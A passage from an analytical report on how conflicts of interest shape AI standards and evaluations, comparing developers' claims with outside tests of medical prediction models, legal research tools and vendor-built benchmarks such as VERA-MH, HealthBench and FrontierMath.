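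The EU also funds four organizations that EU law recognizes as representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work. All four follow JTC 21. Their average yearly grants range from €366,000 for the trade union confederation to €1.65 million for the small-business group, and cover standards of every kind, not only AI. The small-business group convenes the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, which gives it a say in drafting. But none of the four can vote on the final text, and the Commission acknowledges that they still struggle with the time and cost of long procedures. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were nevertheless improving the drafts.

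Public comment lets people who can't afford to attend meetings take part, but they usually see a draft only after its structure is settled. Appeals come even later, and in both US cases the company that complained got redress only from a court, years afterward. ASME investigated itself and missed James's involvement, and the fire association's board upheld a vote that its rules had failed to protect from company influence.

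An outside review can fail in the same way if the reviewer has clients on the committee. The Commission used to rely on the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards in other fields. Ernst & Young works for technology companies and has several people on JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards. Commission staff are assessing them instead.

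Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, would go further and have the Commission preside over standards for politically contested digital products through "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act already allows this, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to issue common specifications unless the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would take the final decision away from companies, but they would not remove every conflict of interest, since a government may also buy the systems it sets rules for.

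## Developers' claims compared with outside tests of AI products

Membership lists and voting records show who took part in setting a standard, but seldom how much they changed it. Once an AI product is on sale, outsiders can test it and compare their results with the developer's claims. Researchers have done this for hospital software and legal research tools. This evidence comes from AI products, so it doesn't rely on analogies with drugs or boilers, although most of the hospital products are narrow prediction models rather than chatbots.

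Developers usually report higher figures than outside testers do. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the developers' interest in the result, because the two groups have rarely tested the same version of a product on the same cases.

### Epic's hospital prediction tools

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to hospitals and had about 41% of the inpatient market in 2025. It also supplies models that predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's own figures for these models with the results of 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

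The usual measure for such models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Take one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives the first patient a higher score than the second:

AUROC = P(score of a patient with the condition > score of a patient without it)

A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
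|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.79 (0.77–0.80) | 7 |
| Sepsis, original version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.55–0.68) | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. For sepsis, Epic gave only the interval.

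The sepsis result matters most because hundreds of US hospitals installed that model. An AUROC of 0.65 means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model gives the wrong patient the higher risk score 35 times in 100, compared with 17 to 24 times on Epic's figures. In one University of Michigan study, the model flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have it. Across 11 sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below the 0.76 at the bottom of Epic's range.

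Other tools did about as well as Epic said. For deterioration and for death in intensive care, Epic's figures and the outside figures differ by only 0.01. Patel and colleagues list the readmission tool among those that fell short of Epic's range, but the two intervals meet at 0.73 after rounding. One hospital in North Carolina got 0.76 with that tool, better than Epic's own result.

Epic's figure was higher than the outside one for all six tools. Exaggeration would produce this pattern, but so would honest reporting. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and a model usually does best on patients like those in its training data. Developers also tend to release the version that scored best in their own tests, and some of that version's lead will have been luck.

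### Different patients, different definitions

The three outside studies of the end-of-life tool found an AUROC of 0.82 among people aged 65 or older, 0.73 among patients with metastatic cancer and 0.71 among cancer patients in hospital. Predicting who will die first is harder when nearly everyone is gravely ill, because there is less to distinguish the patients. The pooled figure of 0.76 therefore depends heavily on which patients were in the studies. The mix of patients may not explain the whole gap between that figure and Epic's 0.89, since even the highest of the three results is below Epic's.

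Definitions can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) showed this for the updated version of Epic's sepsis model, using data from 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so a tester has to decide how to turn those scores into one result.

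Sepsis predictions are usually evaluated once per hospital stay. To do this, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. When they instead evaluated the predictions every hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

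Both scores came from the same model at the same hospitals. Counting by stay gives a higher score partly because it leaves out false alarms that went off long before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them. A vendor could therefore publish 0.86 and a critic 0.62 without either making an error.

Counting by stay isn't good evidence of bias. It gives the figure a vendor would prefer, 0.86, but independent researchers usually count that way too. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, since she has to deal with every alert. Tuttle and colleagues say neither method is right for every purpose, because the hourly result also depends on the time window the tester chooses.

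The original sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model did worse in outside tests partly because of this input and partly because it used nonclinical labels to decide who had sepsis. Both may have been honest mistakes, but an outsider with no stake in the product had less reason to overlook them.

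### A developer's figure that held up

Epic released the updated sepsis model in 2022, with changes that addressed these criticisms. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, using scores it had produced during actual care. They found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, one slightly below Epic's range and two well above it. The updated model also performed better than the original at every site.

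So a developer with an obvious stake in the result can publish an accurate figure. Epic had reason to be careful by then, since outsiders had embarrassed it over the first version, but the study can't show whether that affected the figure's accuracy.

Despite its good AUROC, the model produced many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Only about 3% of encounters in the study involved sepsis, so even a small error rate among the other 97% produces many more false alerts than true ones. A hospital that bought the model because of its AUROC might not expect this.

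The test also left out some of the patients who most needed help. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The exclusion is fair for testing the model as Epic intends hospitals to use it, but a clinician at the University of Michigan, where the share was 30%, might reasonably want to count those patients as missed.

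All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients, so their results are weak evidence of how it performs without tuning. Tuttle and colleagues tested it untuned, and their 0.86 per stay is at the top of Epic's range.

### How often outsiders do the testing

Epic's models have had more outside scrutiny than most medical AI. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) searched for evidence on 36 AI products that analyse eye images and are approved in Europe, Australia or the United States, and found 131 studies. Only 50 (38%) were independent of the manufacturer. The other 81 were funded by the manufacturer, had authors who worked for it, or both.

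The studies were also unevenly spread across products. One product had 22, half had two or fewer, and seven had no published studies. Only ten studies compared two or more products directly. A clinic choosing between two eye-screening systems will therefore probably have to compare figures from different studies, with different patients and perhaps different definitions of disease.

Only 35 of the 131 studies reported which version of the software they tested. Without this information, a buyer can't tell whether a good result applies to the product now on sale, and an outside tester who gets a worse result can't tell whether the manufacturer exaggerated or changed the software.

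Radiology had a similar shortage of evidence in 2020. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed studies for 64 of 100 products on the European market. Of the 237 papers on the other 36 products, 116 were independent of the vendor. Two-thirds of the products with known launch dates had come out since the start of 2018, so researchers had had little time to test them.

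These counts show who did the testing, but not whether manufacturers' studies gave better results. A manufacturer's study may be sound, and it may be the only one anyone was willing to fund.

### Fracture detection with and without industry funding

Comparing company-funded studies with other studies of similar products comes closer to measuring funding bias. The Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found more favourable results in those funded by companies. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of AI software for detecting broken bones in X-rays. Four industry-funded studies and 11 others reported how well the software performed on its own.

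Sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the software found, was 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) with industry funding and 0.89 (0.82 to 0.94) without. Specificity, the share of unbroken bones that it correctly cleared, was lower with industry funding, at 0.86 (0.83 to 0.90) compared with 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) without. If 200 of 1,000 X-rays showed a fracture, the software would miss 12 fractures and raise 112 false alarms at the industry-funded rates, compared with 22 missed fractures and 80 false alarms at the rates without industry funding.

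This is weak evidence of bias, because the intervals overlap and Husarek and colleagues did not statistically compare the two groups. Software with a lower threshold for flagging fractures would also find more of them and raise more false alarms, regardless of who paid for the study. A company might prefer that trade-off because high sensitivity sounds impressive and missing a fracture is worse than checking a false alarm, but choosing it is different from making the software seem better overall.

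The two groups of studies also checked the software's answers differently. All the industry-funded studies in the review relied on X-rays to decide whether a bone was broken. Two of the studies without industry funding used CT scans, which reveal fractures that X-rays miss. Those two studies reported the lowest sensitivities in the review, 0.42 and 0.72, and could account for much of the gap between the groups. One of them also tested software for chest X-rays, where people also struggle to see broken ribs.

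The review contains no evidence that funders biased the test design by avoiding CT to hide misses it would have exposed. Most of the unfunded studies also relied on X-rays.

### Legal research tools

Legal AI companies made bolder claims. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, leading providers said their research tools "avoid" hallucinations and give "hallucination-free" citations, without defining "hallucination" or offering hard evidence. Stanford researchers tested tools from the two largest providers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

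*Hallucination-Free* had to supply its own definition of hallucination. The published version (Magesh, 2025) counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. An answer is incomplete if it doesn't address the question or makes factual claims without citing anything.

In the first results, released in May 2024, LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of questions accurately and Thomson Reuters' tool 19%, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. They had asked questions about statutes and court decisions using Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of guides and templates. The company had designed the tool to decline questions outside that collection, and more than 60% of its answers were incomplete.

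Each side blamed the other for the choice, though their accounts may both be true. The researchers said that Thomson Reuters had refused several requests for access to the more suitable Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Thomson Reuters says in *AI on Trial* that it pointed out the problem and provided the Westlaw tool after seeing an advance copy, days before publication.

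In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis used the first results to advertise that its tool had given accurate answers at more than three times its competitor's rate, though it conceded that the researchers could not make a true head-to-head comparison. University researchers had thus given LexisNexis the kind of comparison a drug sponsor might arrange for itself, in which the rival's product is tested on a task it wasn't made for.

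The researchers then tested the Westlaw tool, which was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time, nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024).

In the Stanford test, 42% of answers were accurate, 33% hallucinated, and the remaining 25% were incomplete. If Thomson Reuters counted every incomplete answer as accurate, its score on the Stanford questions would still be only 67%, so at least 23 points of the gap must have another cause. The company may have used easier questions or a narrower definition of a false answer. Customers' everyday questions could well be easier than a researcher's test questions, and both kinds are worth testing. But lawyers who had read that a tool avoids hallucinations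 probably expected it to do so on hard questions too.

Thomson Reuters also said that researchers should establish benchmarks and definitions "in partnership with those working in the industry", in a statement quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Such a partnership might have prevented the mix-up over products, but it would also have given the company some influence over the definition of a hallucination.

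### Tests that vendors could leave

Vals AI, which later built the SNAP benchmark, offered vendors a more cooperative kind of test, in which law firms wrote the questions and vendors agreed in advance to take part. In its first legal study, from February 2025, vendors could also withdraw from any task or the whole study before publication.

Several vendors withdrew from parts of Vals AI's tests of their products. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* states that LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report, so the results don't include LexisNexis at all. Harvey, a legal AI start-up, withdrew from a task on researching company filings, and vLex withdrew from one on putting events in order. Vals AI disclosed all of this, so readers know where results are missing. A vendor with a good score has little reason to hide it, though a withdrawal doesn't prove that the score was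 bad.

Withdrawals may have only a small effect on the average score. If five products' scores vary with a standard deviation of 8 points and the worst product always withdraws, the average of the remaining four will be about 2.3 points higher than the average of all five. Withdrawals do more harm to law firms that were thinking of buying a missing product.

Vendors could also choose which tasks to enter, which affected their advertising. In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, Thomson Reuters says its CoCounsel product had the highest average of any vendor, at 79.5%. This is correct, but CoCounsel entered only four of the seven tasks. Harvey entered the same four and two others.

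| Task | CoCounsel | Harvey |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Questions about documents | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Summarizing documents | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| Chronologies | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| *Average of these four* | *79.5* | *80.6* |
| Marking up contracts | did not enter | 65.0 |
| Analysing transcripts | did not enter | 77.8 |
| *Average of all tasks entered* | *79.5* | *77.5* |

Harvey scored one point higher than CoCounsel on the tasks that both products attempted, a gap too small to show that Harvey is the better product. CoCounsel ranked first on the overall average only because it attempted fewer tasks. Harvey's average was lower mainly because it also tried marking up contracts, where human lawyers beat every AI tool in the study.

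Vals AI tested legal research separately in July 2025 and published the results that October, again letting vendors withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. vLex agreed to but later withdrew. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), vLex said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. The published results therefore left out the three largest legal research platforms, including the two that the Stanford researchers had criticized.

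*VLAIR* (Vals AI, 2025) reported that the four products that stayed in the study scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers working without AI. These scores and the previous year's 42% don't show that legal research tools improved, because the products and questions were different, and the makers of these four had chosen to make their results public.

ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, was accurate 80% of the time, the same as the average for the three specialist products. The specialists scored higher overall because they cited better sources, and source quality made up 40% of the total score. That weight is easy to defend because lawyers need reliable citations. But Vals AI acknowledges that at least one participant was a customer, and another evaluator might have chosen a different weight.

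Vals AI took some precautions against bias. Vendors did not see the questions beforehand, and the lawyers and librarians who graded the answers did not know which product had produced them. These precautions help protect the published scores from bias, but they can't make up for the scores that vendors withdrew. A buyer might reasonably give more credit to a product with a middling published score than to one with no score.

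### What developers of general models leave out

Like vendors of legal tools, developers of general-purpose models say little about their products' weak points. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what these developers report about seven subjects, including bias, privacy, harmful content and environmental costs, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They collected 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers produced or helped produce the other 37.

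The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for actual results with little explanation, and 3 if a reader could understand how the developer had done the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

These scores measure how much detail a report gives, not whether its results are right. A developer that writes only "we check for bias" may have done careful work and kept it private, and an outsider can describe a poor test at length. The researchers' search method also widens the gap. They found outside work by searching for papers about each subject, and a paper on bias in AI models will nearly always describe a test of bias in some detail. A developer's report covers a whole model and scores low on every subject it skips.

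Commercial interest doesn't fully explain why developers report so little either. In reports issued with new models, companies and nonprofit developers both averaged 0.56. Academic developers did somewhat better, at 0.77, and governments did worse, at 0.36. One person interviewed for the study suggested that nonprofits test less because they have less money.

The decline in reporting over time is harder to explain by inability, because many developers stopped reporting things they had already shown they could report. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023.

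To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said their organization played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Harmful content got more attention because a chatbot that produces it can embarrass the company that deployed it. Several also said that good tests did not exist for some subjects, or that they had nobody to run them. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, and people may find it easier to blame poor methods than to admit hiding a bad result.

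Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test its answers for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study, and they scored those by the same rules as the rest.

The study covers models in general rather than products for a particular sector, so it can't show how much a vendor of counselling chatbots leaves out, but the reasons for leaving information out may well be similar. One company interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. If so, a hospital that refuses to buy a chatbot without detailed safety results may get more information from the vendor than a researcher who simply asks for it.

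## AI benchmarks written or funded by vendors, labs and competitors

Some companies build both a product and the benchmark used to test it. For a few of these benchmarks, public records show which choices the company made, what it disclosed and how it used the scores.

### A vendor's test of suicide risk

Spring Health sells mental health care to employers and health plans. It also led the development of VERA-MH, which tests how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal, and released the code in October 2025.

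Testing a chatbot on people in crisis would be dangerous, so *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play the user. The model plays 100 personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The personas also differ in age, isolation and how openly they talk about suicide. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

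An LLM judge then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no. The rubric has five headings: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. Under each heading, the judge checks for the most serious failures first. The first failure it finds makes the rating either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". If it finds none, the rating is "best practice".

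Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the judge with human clinicians on 90 conversations from an earlier version with ten personas. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

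The judge's alpha against the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, so the two disagreed about a fifth as much as they would have by chance. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77. Three other models had similar alphas when used as the judge, from 0.77 to 0.82.

The judges were less reliable on the most serious failures. Depending on the model, they missed 15% to 23% of clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings. The main judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, underestimated harm in 61 of 1,350 comparisons and overestimated it in 53, so it wasn't generally lenient. The simulated users were a bigger weakness. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user talked about suicide matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, and veiled hints are the hardest for chatbots to detect.

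Spring Health paid for the study and employed all ten researchers, who also held equity in the company, and the six clinicians. The paper discloses this and warns that clinicians who share an employer may agree with each other more than other clinicians would. The conversations and ratings are public, so outside clinicians could test this by rating the same conversations.

But the judge and the clinicians used the same rubric, so their agreement can't show that the rubric covers the right harms. For example, it rewards chatbots for encouraging professional care and counts attempts to replace human support as potentially very harmful. Suicide-prevention guidelines support this preference for human care, which also suits a company that sells therapy.

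### How Spring Health used the score

Spring Health has its own AI tool, which helps members organize their thoughts before their first therapy session. Mathew, the company's chief product officer, writes in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the tool first scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH, already better than general-purpose chatbots. Spring Health then improved the tool's responses between detecting a risk and handing the person over to a clinician, and the score rose to 82. The post tells employers and health plans that the result shows why they need AI designed by clinicians, and invites them to book a demo.

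An intake tool can ask about suicide whenever the risk is unclear, because its users have come for mental health care and a clinician is always on call. A general assistant that did the same would irritate many users, including novelists and students. VERA-MH hardly penalizes unnecessary questions, because only 10 of its 100 personas have no suicide risk and a false alarm counts only as suboptimal. That makes sense for a test of suicide risk, but it favours intake tools when they are compared with general assistants. Bentley and colleagues themselves suggest that different kinds of tools may need different rubrics.

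The product also closely matches the rubric. Mathew says it was "explicitly built to recognize, confirm, respond appropriately to, and escalate" risk, a list much like the rubric's headings. General chatbots did badly at confirming risk in the validation study, where the judge rated them as having high potential for harm in half of its ratings under that heading. The product and the rubric may match because both follow good clinical practice, but a company that writes the rubric has an early advantage in building a product that does well on it.

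Under VERA-MH's rules, the judge receives only the text of the conversation. This may count against Spring Health, whose tool gets no credit for connecting someone to a clinician. General chatbots also get no credit for crisis-line banners in their apps. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research group, reported that apart from such banners, the chatbot apps it studied were not generally safer than the versions available to developers.

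A score of 82 is hard to interpret. Belli and colleagues report 20 numbers for each chatbot, covering four ratings under each of five headings, and say that how best to simplify them needs more research. Mathew gives a single total without explaining the formula. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's ratings are best practice, 20% suboptimal and 10% high potential for harm. Its total is 80 if suboptimal ratings get half credit, 90 if they get full credit, and 70 if they get half credit and each harmful rating also subtracts a full point.

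The rise from 76 to 82 could reflect a safer product, a product tuned to the test, or chance. If each total is an average over the recommended 200 conversations, the standard error of the difference is at most about 4 points, and probably much less, because each conversation's score is itself an average of several ratings. Chance is therefore unlikely, but tuning is harder to rule out because the 100 personas are public and don't change between runs. Belli and colleagues warn that developers could tune their products to the test or pick their best results unless someone independent verifies the settings. Users still benefit if the tool now gives better guidance to someone waiting for a clinician, whatever its score.

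Anyone with access to a chatbot can run VERA-MH on it for about $220. Spring Health's tool is for its members, so outsiders would probably need the company's help to test it, and none appear to have published a test. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 mental health conversations with 77 model variants from eight developers, not including Spring Health.

### The promise of independent governance

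When it announced VERA-MH, Spring Health committed to an independent governing body with a transparent nomination process and strict conflict-of-interest policies. In October 2025, it announced an eleven-person expert council to help refine the test (Spring Health, 2025). Six members are academics, and the other five work for Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Kaiser Permanente, UnitedHealthcare and Evernorth Health Services.

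The announcement did not state who nominated the members or what conflict rules applied to them. Large employers and health plans are the kinds of organizations that buy Spring Health's services. They have good reason to want a test that exposes unsafe products, although a buyer that has already chosen a product may prefer one that product passes.

The test could also affect who gets to sell chatbots. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) urges employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require the standard when they adopt AI. Bentley and colleagues are more cautious and warn against misusing VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. If buyers required it, a vendor would have some control over its competitors' sales, as McDonnell & Miller had through the boiler code. There is no sign that Spring Health has misused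 VERA-MH in that way.

### Companies that gain from finding problems

Leading AI labs pay Mpathic to help improve how their models handle high-risk conversations. Mpathic has also built mPACT, a benchmark that scores the labs' models on such conversations. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Mpathic found that many chatbots handle explicit suicide risk fairly well but nearly all struggle with subtler signs.

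A bad result suggests that the labs need more of Mpathic's help, but a very embarrassing one might drive a client away. We therefore can't tell from Mpathic's commercial interests which way its results may be biased. In this case, Transluce ran a much larger test and found something similar. Newer models had become much better with users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as requests for creative writing about suicide.

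A company may also build a test because it needs accurate results. Sword Health was training its own mental health models and worried that existing evaluations would lead it to improve the wrong things. *MindEval* describes the benchmark that the company built with clinical psychologists and ran on 12 leading models. A company that misjudges its models' weaknesses will waste money on training, so it has a reason to make its internal tests accurate, but it may still choose which results to advertise.

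### OpenAI's HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and the benchmark covers 26 specialties and 49 languages, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty for a harmful answer. The score for a conversation is roughly

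score = (points earned − penalties) / maximum points available

and can't go below zero. Suppose a question about chest pain has 15 points available. An answer that earns 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, but loses 8 for also suggesting an unsafe medicine, scores 2/15, or 13%.

OpenAI's o3 came first with 60%, followed by xAI's Grok 3 with 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52%. The LLM judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. o3's 6-point lead over Grok 3 was smaller than the shift of up to 10 points that Pombal and colleagues attributed to judges' self-preference. This comparison doesn't show that the judge's bias produced the lead, and OpenAI had checked the judge's decisions against physicians' ratings.

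OpenAI also published results that made its models look worse, though a company interested only in advertising could have left them out. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, reports that HealthBench scores dropped by a third when researchers measured worst-case rather than average performance. Models were also unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

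Critics of HealthBench have focused on its rubrics. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians chose and weighted the criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another, and that the benchmark has no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. A reader can't check why one piece of advice earns 8 points and another earns 3. The same criticism would apply to a university's benchmark built the same way. *GAPS* also promotes a competing benchmark, which generates rubrics automatically from medical guidelines, so its criticism isn't disinterested.

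Because HealthBench is open, researchers can change some of OpenAI's choices. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) selects HealthBench's mental health conversations, has clinicians review them, and uses judges from several companies. The mix of judges reduces the risk that one company's judge will favour its own models, but the conversations and criteria still come from OpenAI's project.

### A benchmark released with a product

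In 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The new product came first. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores:

| System or group | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 |
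| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with web access and unlimited time | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 36.1 |

The clinical product beat Claude by 12 points, but its underlying model, GPT-5.4, beat Claude by only 1.1. Most of the lead therefore came from the product's extra features, which include a search tool for medical literature. A hospital choosing between finished products would want to know how Claude or Gemini performed with similar tools. The comparison with physicians is also narrow, because they were writing benchmark answers rather than treating patients.

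Some of OpenAI's choices made the test harder for its own models. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise have appeared. The doctors were probably trying mainly to break OpenAI's models, so their examples would have lowered OpenAI's scores more than its competitors'.

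Before launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The same product scored 59.0 on a deliberately difficult test. Both figures may be right, since they measure different things, but OpenAI could use the test score to show that the product beats its rivals and the doctors' ratings to reassure other doctors. OpenAI also cites outside tests, including Stanford's MedHELM, on which its models rank at the top. These are better evidence that its models are good at medicine than another in-house benchmark would be, but they don't confirm the clinical version's 12-point lead.

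OpenAI has since built a mental health benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies. The new benchmark covers a much wider range of conversations, including everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's safety report on two new models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes sections on both HealthBench and MentalHealthBench.

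OpenAI and Spring Health each chose test topics that fit their business. Spring Health, whose tool is meant to detect risk and refer people to clinicians, tests only suicide risk. OpenAI, whose chatbot is used by a billion people a week to talk about almost anything, tests a wide range of conversations. Suicide risk deserves its own test because mistakes can be fatal, but everyday conversations also need testing because they are so common. Each company can therefore defend its choice in good faith, as with the two hypothetical chatbots that ranked differently on crisis recognition and privacy. A clinic could learn more from both products' results on both tests than from either company's total score.

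### A lab that paid for someone else's benchmark

A lab can also fund a benchmark published by another organization. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better on FrontierMath than earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

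Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But for more than a month, readers could not have known that one of the labs likely to be ranked by the test had paid for it and could see the questions. Even a lab that never trains on the problems can use them to decide which version of a model to develop further.

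*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that organizations outside the leading labs evaluate AI capabilities. It lists Epoch AI among those that already do some of this work. But Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows that an outside organization may still depend on a lab's money and accept restrictions on what it can disclose.

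### Competitors as critics

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking run by LMArena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Its lead author and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes in the ranking. The paper found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

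Publishing only the best of several scores can overstate a model's quality. If the 27 versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best score would have been about two standard deviations above their true level. Some versions were probably better than others, though, and a company that releases the best one gives its users a better model. Votes after the release would also gradually correct a lucky score, but not if the company releases a different version. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place, while the version it released to the public later ranked about 32nd.

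LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that its policy on testing unreleased models was public, and that any developer could submit them. It argued that one company's choice to run more tests isn't unfair to another. Even with equal access to private testing, published scores would still be too high, and a small company would have fewer versions to submit. Cohere had an obvious interest in lowering its competitors' rankings, but LMArena also had an interest in defending its leaderboard and keeping the large labs involved. We can't tell from these interests who was right about the statistics. The paper's co-authors included researchers from several universities, and readers could check much of the argument against public data.

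The business-software company Iterate.ai ranks other companies' systems on a benchmark called IBIB, or IB², which covers work such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases rather than safety. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) say in *IB²* that the benchmark's design cannot remove their conflict of interest. Iterate.ai left out its own products, but it had originally built the questions to test them, so the questions may reflect what its own systems do well.

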